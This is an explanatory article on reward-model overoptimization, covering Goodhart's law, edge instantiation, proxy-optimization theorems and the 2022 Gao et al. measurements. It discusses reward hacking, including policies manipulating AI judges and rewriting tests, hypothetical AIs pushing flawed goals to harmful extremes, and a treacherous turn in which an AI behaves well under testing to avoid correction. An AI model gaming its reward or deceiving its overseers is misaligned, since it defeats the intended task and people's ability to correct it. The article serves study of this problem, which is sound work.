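# From edge instantiation to reward-model overoptimization: did the measurements bear out the classical worry?

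## Reward models, optimization pressure and Goodhart's law

Overoptimization occurs when an AI system keeps raising the score it is trained on while the quality that score is meant to measure gets worse. Writers on AI risk had long argued that a strong optimizer with a flawed goal would end at a strange extreme that nobody wanted, which they called edge instantiation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured a related effect in language models. As the score went up, true quality first rose and then fell, along a smooth curve. Such measurements may bear out the older worry, soften it, or concern a different problem. Much depends on whether developers can stop optimizing in time, and on whether the damage stays gradual in more capable systems.

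### Why the goal is a proxy

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behavior to collect more reward. The reward is easy to specify in chess, because the rules define a win, but most goals have no such definition. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward must be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how to express "clean" in those terms. A designer can write a simpler rule that roughly captures the intention, but the robot will often satisfy the rule without doing what the designer intended.

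Such a rule is a proxy reward, and the quality it stands for is the true reward. Developers face the same gap between the two when they want a language model to give helpful and truthful answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that training cannot use the true reward directly because people's preferences are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe, and a property like truthfulness is hard to define algorithmically. The survey calls a reward misspecified if it does not preserve the order in which the true objective ranks the possible answers. By that standard, a proxy can be wrong about how much better one answer is than another and still give the best answer the highest score, but it becomes a problem when a worse answer scores highest.

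Christiano and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, replaced the hand-written rule with a learned one. A person watched two clips of the agent's behavior, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A neural network, the reward model, learned to predict those picks, and the agent trained on its predictions. This let people teach behavior they could recognize but not define or demonstrate. With 900 comparisons and less than an hour of training, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright.

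In the same experiments, when the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endlessly repeating volleys. The agent's play had moved away from the clips used to train the reward model, which had captured only part of the true reward. A learned reward saves the designer from writing a rule but is still a proxy, and Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep supplying comparisons while the agent learns.

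### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) grew out of this work. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, dates the method's first use on language models to 2019. RLHF became famous when OpenAI applied it to InstructGPT, a model for following instructions, and then to ChatGPT.

Developers start with a language model that has learned to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Given a question, such a model may continue with more questions, so developers first train it on example instructions with good answers. Lambert puts the number of examples at about 10,000 for the ChatGPT-era recipe. The resulting model is called the base policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible actions in each situation. Here the situation is the user's prompt and the action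 is a complete answer.

Developers then collect two or more answers to the same prompt, and people mark the one they prefer. InstructGPT's developers used about 33,000 prompts for this step. The reward model that learns from these choices is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for each prompt and answer.

People supplied choices, though, and the reward model has to output scores. The Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians have used since 1952, connects the two. If answer A has the score a and answer B has the score b, then

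P(a person prefers A to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

The formula gives two answers with equal scores a 50% probability each of being chosen. A one-point lead raises an answer's probability to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. Training adjusts the network to reduce a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the choice people made. The penalty is 0.13 if the chosen answer led by two points and 2.13 if it trailed by two.

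The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing, and a single score has no meaning by itself. A more serious limitation is that the comparisons constrain scores only for the kinds of answers that people compared. The network still scores very unusual answers, but only by extrapolation.

Once they have a reward model, developers can optimize against it by reinforcement learning. The policy generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the base policy, and the training then maximizes

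average reward − β × KL(optimized policy ‖ base policy)

where KL is a measure of how far the policy has moved (defined below) and β is a number that the developers set. This problem has an exact solution, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give before they turn to their own results. The best policy multiplies the base probability of each answer by exp(reward/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose one answer scores two points more than another. With β = 1, it gains on its rival by a factor of about 7. With β = 0.25, the factor is about 3,000. Lowering β is thus one way to apply more optimization pressure, and under enough pressure the highest scores dominate whether or not they are correct.

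Best-of-n is simpler. A developer draws n answers from the base policy, scores them with the reward model, and keeps the one with the highest score. The policy's parameters don't change, but the selected answers follow a new distribution, which amounts to a new policy. When n = 1, this is the base policy itself. Increasing n raises the expected score and the distance from the base policy.

Developers now use other proxies besides reward models trained on human choices. Lambert describes RLHF as one part of a longer training sequence that now includes verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem or runs tests on code. Some developers also have an AI judge make the comparisons. Wang and colleagues argue that both remain proxies. An AI judge's blind spots affect the reward, and a checker that looks only at the final answer rewards a lucky guess as much as a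 sound derivation.

### Measuring how far a policy has moved

To compare different amounts of optimization, researchers need a measure of distance from the base policy. They mostly use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For each possible answer y, let p(y) be its probability under the base policy and q(y) its probability under the optimized policy. Then

KL = sum over all y of q(y) × log(q(y) / p(y))

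With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical.

Beirami and colleagues use a toy model that makes the arithmetic easy. It can give only two answers, a good one and a bad one, each with probability 1/2. Best-of-2 returns the bad answer only if both draws are bad, which happens a quarter of the time. The probabilities have moved from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.75 and 0.25, so

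KL = 0.75 × log(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 × log(0.25/0.5) = 0.304 − 0.173 = 0.131 nats

A policy that always gave the good answer would be at log 2, or 0.693 nats, and further selection could not take it beyond that.

A real language model can give an enormous number of different answers, each of them very improbable. For best-of-n in this setting researchers use a standard formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

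The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the base policy can be derived by placing all possible answers on a line in order of score, from the worst at 0 to the best at 1, spaced so that a draw from the base policy is equally likely to land anywhere. The highest of n draws lies below a position u only if all n draws do, which has probability u^n. Its density at u is therefore n × u^(n−1), compared with 1 under the base policy. The logarithm of this ratio is log n + (n − 1) × log u. The average of log u for the highest of n draws is −1/n, so the average log ratio, which is the KL divergence, is log n − (n − 1)/n.

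The KL divergence of best-of-n from the base policy, given by ln n − (n − 1)/n, is about 1.4 nats for n = 10 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. An average log-ratio of 5.9 means that a typical selected answer is about 370 times as probable under best-of-1,000 as under the base policy. The divergence grows slowly with n, and even at n = 60,000, the highest value in the largest experiment by Gao and colleagues, it reached only about 10 nats.

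Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is an upper bound. In the toy model with two answers, it gives 0.193 nats for n = 2, where the true value is 0.131, and it keeps growing with n while the true value stays below 0.693. The error is small when no single answer is likely. If no answer has a probability above one in a billion, the error at n = 1,000 is at most 0.002 nats by their bound. The formula is therefore accurate for long, varied answers but can overstate the true value for short or predictable ones.

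KL divergence has another weakness as a measure of optimization. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for a comparable amount of optimization. A policy can also drift in ways that increase KL without affecting either the proxy or the true reward. They advise against using KL to compare optimization methods.

### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

Economists ran into the problem with proxies long before machine learning researchers did. Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," was written by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

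Overoptimization of a reward model is an instance of Goodhart's law, and Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting. A model that overfits does well on its training examples but badly, by the same measure, on new examples of the same task. In overoptimization, the policy gets better at earning the proxy reward on both old and new prompts, but a higher proxy reward no longer means better performance on the true goal.

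Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four reasons why a proxy can diverge from its goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. These often occur together. Garrabrant illustrated all four with height and basketball in *New paper* (2018), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the proxy. If the proxy equals the true goal plus random error, choosing the highest proxy value selects partly for the goal and partly for lucky error. Height helps in basketball, for example, but a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably have been worse than the best player at the time, who stood 6 feet 3 inches. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure, but it is fairly mild. If goal and error are independent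 and normally distributed with equal variance, half of any gain in the proxy is a gain in the true value, so the true value lags behind the proxy but keeps rising with it. Gao and colleagues point out that a fall in the true reward needs another explanation, either a different kind of Goodhart effect or error with a different distribution.

Of the four kinds of Goodhart's law, extremal Goodhart is the closest to edge instantiation. It occurs when optimization reaches cases unlike those where people observed the link between proxy and goal. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play at all. The link may fail because the proxy was too simple to begin with, or because different rules apply at the extreme. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained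 on comparisons in which the longer answer was always better. The model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers after more text stops adding anything. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than the regressional kind, because behavior changes sharply as a system scales up.

Causal Goodhart occurs when a proxy is correlated with the goal but raising the proxy doesn't advance the goal. For example, someone who wants to be taller might notice that basketball players are tall and take up basketball. Answer length can fail as a proxy in the same way. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to favor length, and a policy can then earn reward by padding its answers without making them more informative.

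Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent that has its own goals and acts on the proxy because it knows someone is selecting on it. For example, aspiring basketball professionals might lie about their height. Data from before the selection began would not show this, because nobody then had a reason to lie. In RLHF, the second agent could be the policy itself, if it became able to manipulate the reward model. Gao and colleagues considered their 2022 models too weak for that and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones. By 2026, Wang and colleagues counted manipulating AI judges and rewriting tests among the established forms of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the proxy instead of doing the intended task.

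## The classical argument that maximizing a flawed goal leads to extremes

Extremal Goodhart explains how a proxy can fail in unusual cases, but not whether an optimizer will reach them. According to the classical argument, it usually will, because the highest-scoring option tends to be unusual. In *Edge instantiation*, an article last edited in 2016, Eliezer Yudkowsky hypothesized that this holds for most goals that people might write down or teach to an AI. The maximum of such a goal would lie at an edge of the space of possible solutions, and people would see it as a "weird extreme."

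Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was writing about "advanced agents," AI systems that search far more options than people can. He claimed that the problem was real and important and that most simple fixes would fail, but he did not claim that it was unsolvable.

### From surprising solutions to extreme ones

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a broader problem, perverse instantiation, in which an AI does what its designers asked, but in a destructive way they did not foresee. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of part of the book, gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make people smile. It might act directly on their facial muscles or brain chemistry instead of making them happy.

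Designers can make this mistake because they consider fewer options than the AI does. *Unforeseen maximum*, an article on the website Arbital, where Yudkowsky and others explained AI alignment, describes how this happens. A programmer sees that, of the options she can think of, the one with the highest proxy score is also good by her own standards. She concludes that an AI maximizing this score will choose it. But the AI searches a larger set and finds an option that scores higher and is much worse by her standards.

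In 2009, for example, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximize its gain in compressing sensory data, that is, in describing its observations more compactly. He expected this goal to motivate science and art. Yudkowsky suggested that the AI could score more easily by building a device that encrypts a very regular stream of ones and zeros and then reveals the key. The data would look random until the key arrived, and would then compress almost completely.

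An unforeseen maximum could be an ordinary option that the designer missed. Edge instantiation is the further claim that it tends to be extreme. Yudkowsky's main example responds to the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who suggested in 2001 that an AI could learn to promote human happiness from pictures of smiling people. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful AI with this goal would fill the reachable universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. The goal doesn't mention size, but a given amount of matter yields more faces if each one is smaller, so maximizing their number pushes their size to the minimum. An AI that picked at random among everything that counts as a smile might also surprise its designers, but it wouldn't favor the smallest smiles.

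Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called the example contradictory because it assumes an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. Hibbard pointed out that even simple neural networks can learn the difference. *Superintelligence 12* reports Bostrom's answer to objections of this kind, which is that the AI would know what its designers meant, but its goal would still be smiles. This removes the contradiction but doesn't answer Hibbard's point about training, because designers could add tiny smiley faces to the training pictures as examples of what doesn't count. The remaining disagreement is about whether correcting one such error leaves others that are just as bad.

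### Why patches and modest goals may fail

Yudkowsky's other example borrows from the story of the sorcerer's apprentice. Someone instructs an AI to fill a cauldron, and it floods the workplace. The simplest explanation is that its score rises with the amount of water, so 4,000 buckets score higher than four. If the designer foresees this and forbids the AI to move more than 50 kilograms of material, the maximum moves to another extreme. The AI can stay under the limit while building other machines, which then flood the workplace.

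Prohibiting an option leaves in place the scoring rule that made it attractive, so the best remaining option is often similar to the forbidden one. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates this with an AI that maximizes human happiness and starts planning to give people heroin. When its programmers penalize heroin, it turns to cocaine. When they penalize all known drugs, it considers inventing a new one. After further penalties, it plans to pay people to administer heroin, and then to advertise the drug. After the last patch, it goes back to harmless favors and seems safe until it becomes capable enough to alter human brains so that they produce their own opiates.

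This pattern depends on three conditions. The AI must be searching for whatever meets its criterion, there must be too many options for anyone to list, and the designers must lack an exact definition of what they value. Tic-tac-toe fails the second condition because a designer who bans the center square can check every other square for an equivalent move. Language models meet it because the number of possible answers is enormous. They also meet the third, since a reward model only approximates human preferences. How hard they search is less clear and depends on how much optimization developers apply.

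In a comment on the article, Paul Christiano, lead author on the 2017 experiments with human comparisons, doubted that anyone would build an AI to maximize a goal subject to a list of ad hoc penalties, because such a design looked doomed. Yudkowsky replied that advanced systems, whatever their overall design, would probably maximize something over a rich set of options at some stage. Standard RLHF falls between these positions because its KL penalty applies to any movement away from the base policy, so developers don't have to foresee each bad behavior.

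Another remedy is to limit the goal. The designer of the cauldron-filling AI could assign a score of 1 to any outcome with at least four buckets of water in the cauldron and 0 to everything else, so that water beyond four buckets would not raise the score. But an AI that maximizes its expected score would still gain from raising the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99%, for instance by building helpers that keep refilling the cauldron in case something goes wrong. Bostrom makes the same argument about an AI with the goal of making exactly ten paperclips. Even after it appears to have made ten, it can always raise its expected score by checking again.

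The designer could go further and have the AI accept any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999. Economists call this satisficing, which means settling for an option that is good enough. Flooding the workplace still meets the threshold, so the rule permits the extreme plan without favoring it. Yudkowsky argues that other parts of the system may favor it. If the component that proposes plans searches for the ones that use the least disk space, and flooding needs less than a careful plan, the component will propose flooding. A satisficing AI might also build a second AI that maximizes, since that would meet the threshold too.

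This part of the argument is weaker than the part about maximizers. A threshold doesn't rule out extreme outcomes, but reaching one still requires some hidden stage of strong optimization that happens to point toward it. Yudkowsky considered such a stage very likely in a system that modifies itself, but he gave no proof. Some later proposals are meant to limit how strongly a system selects among options. Quantilizers, for example, choose at random among the better ones.

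### Two premises about values

Someone who rejects either of two assumptions has little reason to expect edge instantiation. One is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly intelligent system can have almost any goal. If intelligence alone led an AI to pursue what people really meant, a badly worded goal would do no harm. Bostrom's reply about smiles relies on this thesis, because he separates what the AI understands from what it pursues.

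The other assumption is that human values are complex, meaning that no short description captures them. If they were simple, designers could write them down in full, and the most extreme solution would also be the best one. Arbital compares looking for a simple goal that matches human values to looking for a 1,000-byte program that roughly reproduces the text of *Hamlet*, and no one should expect such a program to exist.

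A reward model can represent far more of what people value than a simple rule like "maximize smiles" can. Arbital treats this as an improvement but not a solution, because the maximum of a large learned function can also lie somewhere nobody foresaw, especially after the AI becomes more capable. The complexity premise implies that no short proxy can be exact, but it leaves open how close a long, learned proxy can come.

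### Russell's observation and a theorem

Yudkowsky takes his general reason for expecting extremes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In a 2014 discussion on Edge.org, Russell wrote that a system optimizing a function of many variables, when its objective depends on only some of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values." If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad for them. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that maximizes human safety and so drives human freedom to zero.

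Russell wrote that this happens "often." *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when it must happen. In its model, the true value depends on L attributes of the world, and the proxy depends on only J of them, where J is smaller than L. Both functions are continuous and increase with each attribute they depend on. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. Resources are scarce, so a cost function, which is also continuous and increases with every attribute, must stay within a fixed limit. The optimizer starts at a feasible state and moves continuously through other feasible states until the proxy approaches the highest value it can reach.

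Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if this process settles at a single state, every attribute that the proxy omits is at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the optimizer could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy counts. That would increase the score, so the process could not have settled at that state.

Pushing an attribute to its minimum isn't always disastrous, and the optimizer may do some good before it gets there. Suppose a designer has 100 units of a resource to divide between x and y. The true value is √x + √y, so both matter and each has diminishing returns. The proxy is √x alone. The table shows what happens as the optimizer moves units from y to x. The last column uses ln x + ln y as the true value instead. The proxy would then be ln x, which also reaches its maximum at x = 100.

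| Units given to x | Proxy √x | True value √x + √y | True value ln x + ln y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 12.6 | 6.8 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 | 7.8 |
| 90 | 9.5 | 12.6 | 6.8 |
| 99 | 9.9 | 10.9 | 4.6 |
| 99.99 | 10.0 | 10.1 | 0.0 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 10.0 | falls without limit |

At x = 10, y has most of the resource, so moving units to x raises both the true value and the proxy. The true value peaks at x = 50. After that, each unit moved takes away more value from y than it adds to x, but the proxy doesn't include that loss and keeps rising until y has nothing left. The endpoint, x = 100, is the edge in Yudkowsky's sense, and the true value's rise and fall on the way there is an overoptimization curve like those Gao and colleagues later measured. If an optimizer started at x = 60, it would also end at x = 100, but the true value would fall from the start.

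The example is a two-attribute version of one that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use. They imagine a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Rewarding only revenue and engagement raises the true value at first, but then it levels off and falls quickly. Rewarding any other pair also ends in a loss.

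The true value never drops below 10 in the square-root version, but it has no lower limit in the logarithmic one. Going from x = 99 to x = 99.99 raises the proxy, ln x, by only 0.01 but lowers the true value by 4.6. The main theorem identifies when losses can grow without limit. It requires that, for every number u, the set of feasible states with a true value of at least u is compact, which here means that the set includes its boundary and does not extend forever in any direction. Loosely, a large enough change to the world in any direction makes it either infeasible or bad.

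Suppose the condition holds, and take any number u, any proxy of the kind described and any attribute it omits. If the floor of the omitted attribute is low enough, optimizing the proxy eventually leaves the true value at u or lower. Since u can be any number, a low enough floor allows the loss to be as large as one likes. Conversely, if the set is not compact for some u, there is a proxy that the optimizer can push to its limit while the true value keeps returning to at least u.

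Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a more intuitive condition that guarantees compactness. The value and cost functions must each be a sum of separate terms, one per attribute, and the cost of raising an attribute must never fall below some fixed positive rate. For each attribute, the ratio of the true value gained from a small increase to the cost of that increase must never rise as the attribute grows, and must approach zero. More of the same thing therefore has to become less and less worthwhile.

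The theorem applies to a fixed proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that a person who revises the proxy at regular intervals can improve outcomes, up to a point, if the optimizer wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough between revisions. This supports Christiano and colleagues' advice to keep collecting comparisons during training.

### How much the theorem establishes

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), accepts the proof but disputes its significance. He points out that the theorem guarantees harm only if some variable can fall low enough, which it may not be able to do. In his example, the true value is x + y, the proxy is x, neither variable can fall below zero, and the constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. From any start, optimizing the proxy pushes x to its maximum and y to zero, for a true value of about 4.25. That is a loss for someone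 who started at x = y = 3, with a true value of 6, but a small gain for someone who started at x = y = 2, with a true value of 4, even though the compactness condition holds in both cases.

Neth also objects that the condition excludes any true value with a lower limit. If there is a limit to how bad things can get, every feasible state is at least as good as that limit, and the feasible states extend forever once the floors are set aside, as the theorem requires. Yet optimizing a proxy can clearly do damage in such a world. The theorem therefore doesn't cover every case of overoptimization or establish that optimizing flawed proxies generally ends in catastrophe.

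In another of his examples, the true value is x + 2y, the cost limit is x + y ≤ 5 and the proxy is y. Every unit moved from x to y raises the true value, so the proxy and the true value reach their maximum together, even though x, the omitted attribute, ends at its minimum. Diminishing returns or rising costs make the extreme harmful, because they turn a good trade into a bad one if the optimizer keeps making it.

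The model also covers only proxies that leave something out. A reward model can misjudge an attribute it includes, such as an answer's accuracy, and the theorem doesn't directly address such errors. Yudkowsky used the name "Goodhart's Curse" for a more general mechanism, which Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* explains with a choice among ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the designer's estimates of them are typically off by $2. The other five each lose $20, and the estimates are typically off by $100. The errors are as likely to be too low as too high, but an optimizer that takes the highest estimate will pick a bad action about nine times in ten, because at least one of the bad actions is usually overestimated by enough to look best.

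### What the classical argument predicts

Taken together, these writings yield four predictions that experiments can test:

1. The options with the highest proxy scores are strange, and qualities that the proxy omits are at or near their worst.
2. When designers block one bad solution, the optimizer finds another, often a similar one.
3. Failures become worse as a system becomes more capable.
4. In weaker systems, failures are absent or mild, and the repairs that developers make seem to work.

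To test the prediction about extremes, researchers have to read the answers that score highest, because a fall in the average true reward could mean that the answers have become bizarre or only a little worse. To test whether the problem resists patches, they have to fix one flaw and then optimize further. For example, developers could penalize a policy for long answers and check whether it learns another way to raise its score without improving its answers.

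The prediction about capability follows from the number of options the AI can search. Arbital's *Context disaster* describes a case where the goal stays the same but the set of options widens. The highest-scoring option in the narrow set is beneficial, but the wider set contains a harmful option that scores higher. For example, an AI with few abilities can make people smile only by doing its job well, while one with advanced technology can manufacture smiley faces. A wider set is also more likely to contain an option whose score is far too high by mistake.

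For the same reason, early failures should look manageable. In Arbital's story, an AI that controls some simple robots discovers that it can produce smiles by tickling people. The programmers block this method but leave the AI's flawed goal unchanged. Yudkowsky warned that developers who rely on experiments would wrongly conclude from such episodes that they had learned to handle the problem. A capable AI might also behave well during testing because it expects its programmers to correct it otherwise, which Bostrom calls a treacherous turn. Edge instantiation doesn't require such deception.

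Yudkowsky's argument predicts mild, fixable failures in today's systems, but we would also expect them if the problem were manageable, so they don't favor either view. The classical argument would lose support if failures stayed mild and repairs kept working as systems searched more widely, and would gain some if repairs that once worked began to fail.

None of these writings predicted the shape or speed of the decline. Arbital says the exact conditions for Goodhart's Curse "have not yet been written out in a convincing way," and mentions the mild case of normally distributed errors as an exception. Neth notes that the result about floors concerns only the long run, not how fast an optimizer gets there. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume that the optimizer reaches the proxy's maximum, while developers of language models usually stop optimizing well before that.

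A complete description of the proxy would not have been enough to predict the curve. In the two-variable example, the optimizer follows the same path and the true value peaks at x = 50 whether we calculate that value with square roots or logarithms. With square roots, the true value falls 4.1 points from its peak, with more than half of the loss coming after x = 90. With logarithms, the loss has no limit. The difference depends entirely on how much people need the last units of y, which the proxy omits.

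## The 2022 experiments that measured overoptimization

Theory did not determine the shape of the decline, so researchers had to measure it. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI did so with human judges in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They used RLHF to train language models to summarize Reddit posts in a sentence or two.

The researchers trained policies against one reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths, to see how far they could optimize against it. People compared the results with summaries that the posts' authors had written. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually people's approval fell as the predictions rose.

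Stiennon and colleagues published samples from a policy that had moved 250 nats from the base policy. The policy's summary of a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby." Summaries of unrelated posts repeated the same misspellings and stock phrases, and most ended with a plea such as "pls halp." The summaries were long and badly written, but they still conveyed the gist of each post.

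Another of the team's tests suggests where the pleas came from. The researchers added "What should I do?" to the end of summaries from a Reddit forum for embarrassing stories, where people don't ask for advice. A reward model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) gave the altered summary the higher score about two-thirds of the time. One with 6.7 billion parameters did so only about a quarter of the time. Many posts elsewhere on Reddit do ask for advice, so the smaller model had probably learned to reward the question itself. The heavily optimized summaries thus seem to exaggerate features that often accompany a good summary, which is roughly what the classical argument predicts.

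The learned proxy still did better than ROUGE, an older, hand-designed proxy that scores a summary by its overlap with a human-written one. With best-of-n selection, summary quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level under ROUGE than under the reward model.

Collecting the training comparisons for this project took labelers thousands of hours, and measuring a precise curve with human judges would require many more judgments at each level of optimization. Gao and colleagues therefore looked for a way to score any number of answers with little human labor.

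### A reward model in place of the human judge

Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the gold reward model, treating its scores as the true reward. They made 100,000 comparisons, each between two answers to the same prompt, and always labeled the answer with the higher gold score as better. They set aside 10% of the comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models on the rest. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, so the largest was half the size of the gold model.

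The researchers then optimized a policy against one proxy's score at a time and tracked both scores. Most experiments used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters, and a few used one with 6 billion. Both belonged to OpenAI's GPT-3 family of language models and had already learned from human-written example answers. For reinforcement learning, they used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much the policy can change at each step. They set the KL penalty to zero except when they were studying its effect.

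Measuring best-of-n naively is wasteful because each trial of best-of-1,000 takes 1,000 new answers. OpenAI's 2022 article *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes a more efficient method that draws one large set of answers and averages over every possible subset of size n. With four answers and n = 2, for example, there are six possible pairs. The answer with the highest proxy score ranks first in three of them, the second-highest in two and the third-highest in one. Weighting these answers' gold scores by 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6 gives the estimated true reward of best-of-2. The same four answers also give an estimate for best-of-3.

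Reward scores have no natural zero, so Gao and colleagues shifted each model's scores to make the base policy's average zero. The sign of a gold score therefore shows whether optimization has made the answers better or worse than the base policy's. They also scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

### Two formulas for the true reward

The gold score rose and then fell under both methods. Gao and colleagues described it as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves more like an ordinary distance. If R is the average gold score, the formulas are

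Best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

The coefficients α and β come from fitting the formula to data, and they differ between the two methods and from one proxy to another. A larger α means that true reward rises faster with distance at first, and a larger β means that the returns shrink faster. This β is unrelated to the β that sets the strength of the KL penalty in training.

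*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) explains why the square root of KL appears. If scores under the base policy have a standard deviation of σ and extreme scores are no more common than in a normal distribution, no optimization method can raise the average score by more than σ × √(2 × KL). Best-of-n comes close to this limit when scores are normally distributed. With σ = 1 and n = 1,000, the limit is 3.44, and the highest of 1,000 draws averages 3.24. The bound does not cover heavy-tailed scores, where very large errors are more common. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds best-of-n less vulnerable to these errors than reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

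Mroueh's bound accounts for a score that rises roughly in proportion to d, as the proxy scores did. It puts an upper limit on the true reward but doesn't determine the shape of the curve below that limit. Gao and colleagues tried different expressions on their data to find the second term in each formula, which makes the true reward fall.

Their formula for reinforcement learning is known to be wrong very close to the base policy, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes this but gave worse predictions at larger distances. They also tried replacing log d with a power of d, which adds a third coefficient to fit. The best-fitting powers were small, where the expression behaves much like a logarithm. With a power of 1, the formula becomes the one for best-of-n.

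### Where each curve peaks

The best-of-n formula is a parabola with slope α − 2βd, so the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). (One caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) The gain falls back to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence at the peak.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d. It reaches zero at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the true reward peaks at β × d. The gain falls back to zero at d = exp(α/β), which is about 2.7 times the distance at the peak and 7.4 times the KL divergence there. Relative to the distance at its peak, this curve loses its gain later than the parabola does.

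The table's example uses invented coefficients, with α = 1 for best-of-n, α = 0.5 for reinforcement learning, and β = 0.2 for both. They reflect the finding that reinforcement learning needs more KL for a similar amount of optimization.

| KL (nats) | n needed for best-of-n | R, best-of-n | R, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 150 | 1.20 | 0.72 |
| 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.25 (peak) | 0.79 |
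| 10 | 60,000 | 1.16 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 1.4 billion | 0.47 | 0.90 (peak) |
| 25 | 2 × 10^11 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 7 × 10^43 | −10 | 0.39 |
| 148 | 8 × 10^64 | −17 | 0 |

In this example, best-of-n performs best with about 1,400 draws. Using 60,000 instead would take 43 times as much work and lose 7% of the gain. Losing all of it would take about 200 billion draws per prompt. Best-of-n needs so much computation to optimize further that a developer would usually stop long before the formula reaches zero. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because without a penalty KL grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so doubling the length of a run roughly quadruples the KL.

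In OpenAI's experience up to early 2022, reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization typically reached about 10 nats of divergence before the true reward began to fall. With a better proxy, the true reward can peak at a larger divergence, and OpenAI hoped to reach much larger divergences by improving its reward models.

### Predictions beyond the fitted data

A formula with two adjustable coefficients can fit many curves, so it is more convincing if it also predicts new data. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had results only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats). They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), and the formula predicted the new gold scores well.

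The test was genuine but covered a fairly short stretch of the curve, since d rose only from 2.4 to 3.2 while the number of draws rose 60-fold. The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker. Gao and colleagues state in the version they published in 2023 that they had seen all of the data before choosing the formula. They then fitted its coefficients to the early part of each run and checked the predictions against the rest.

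The researchers could predict the true reward better than the proxy scores they were optimizing. The proxy scores kept rising roughly in proportion to d, but a straight line did not fit the best-of-n scores well, and extrapolations for both methods were too low.

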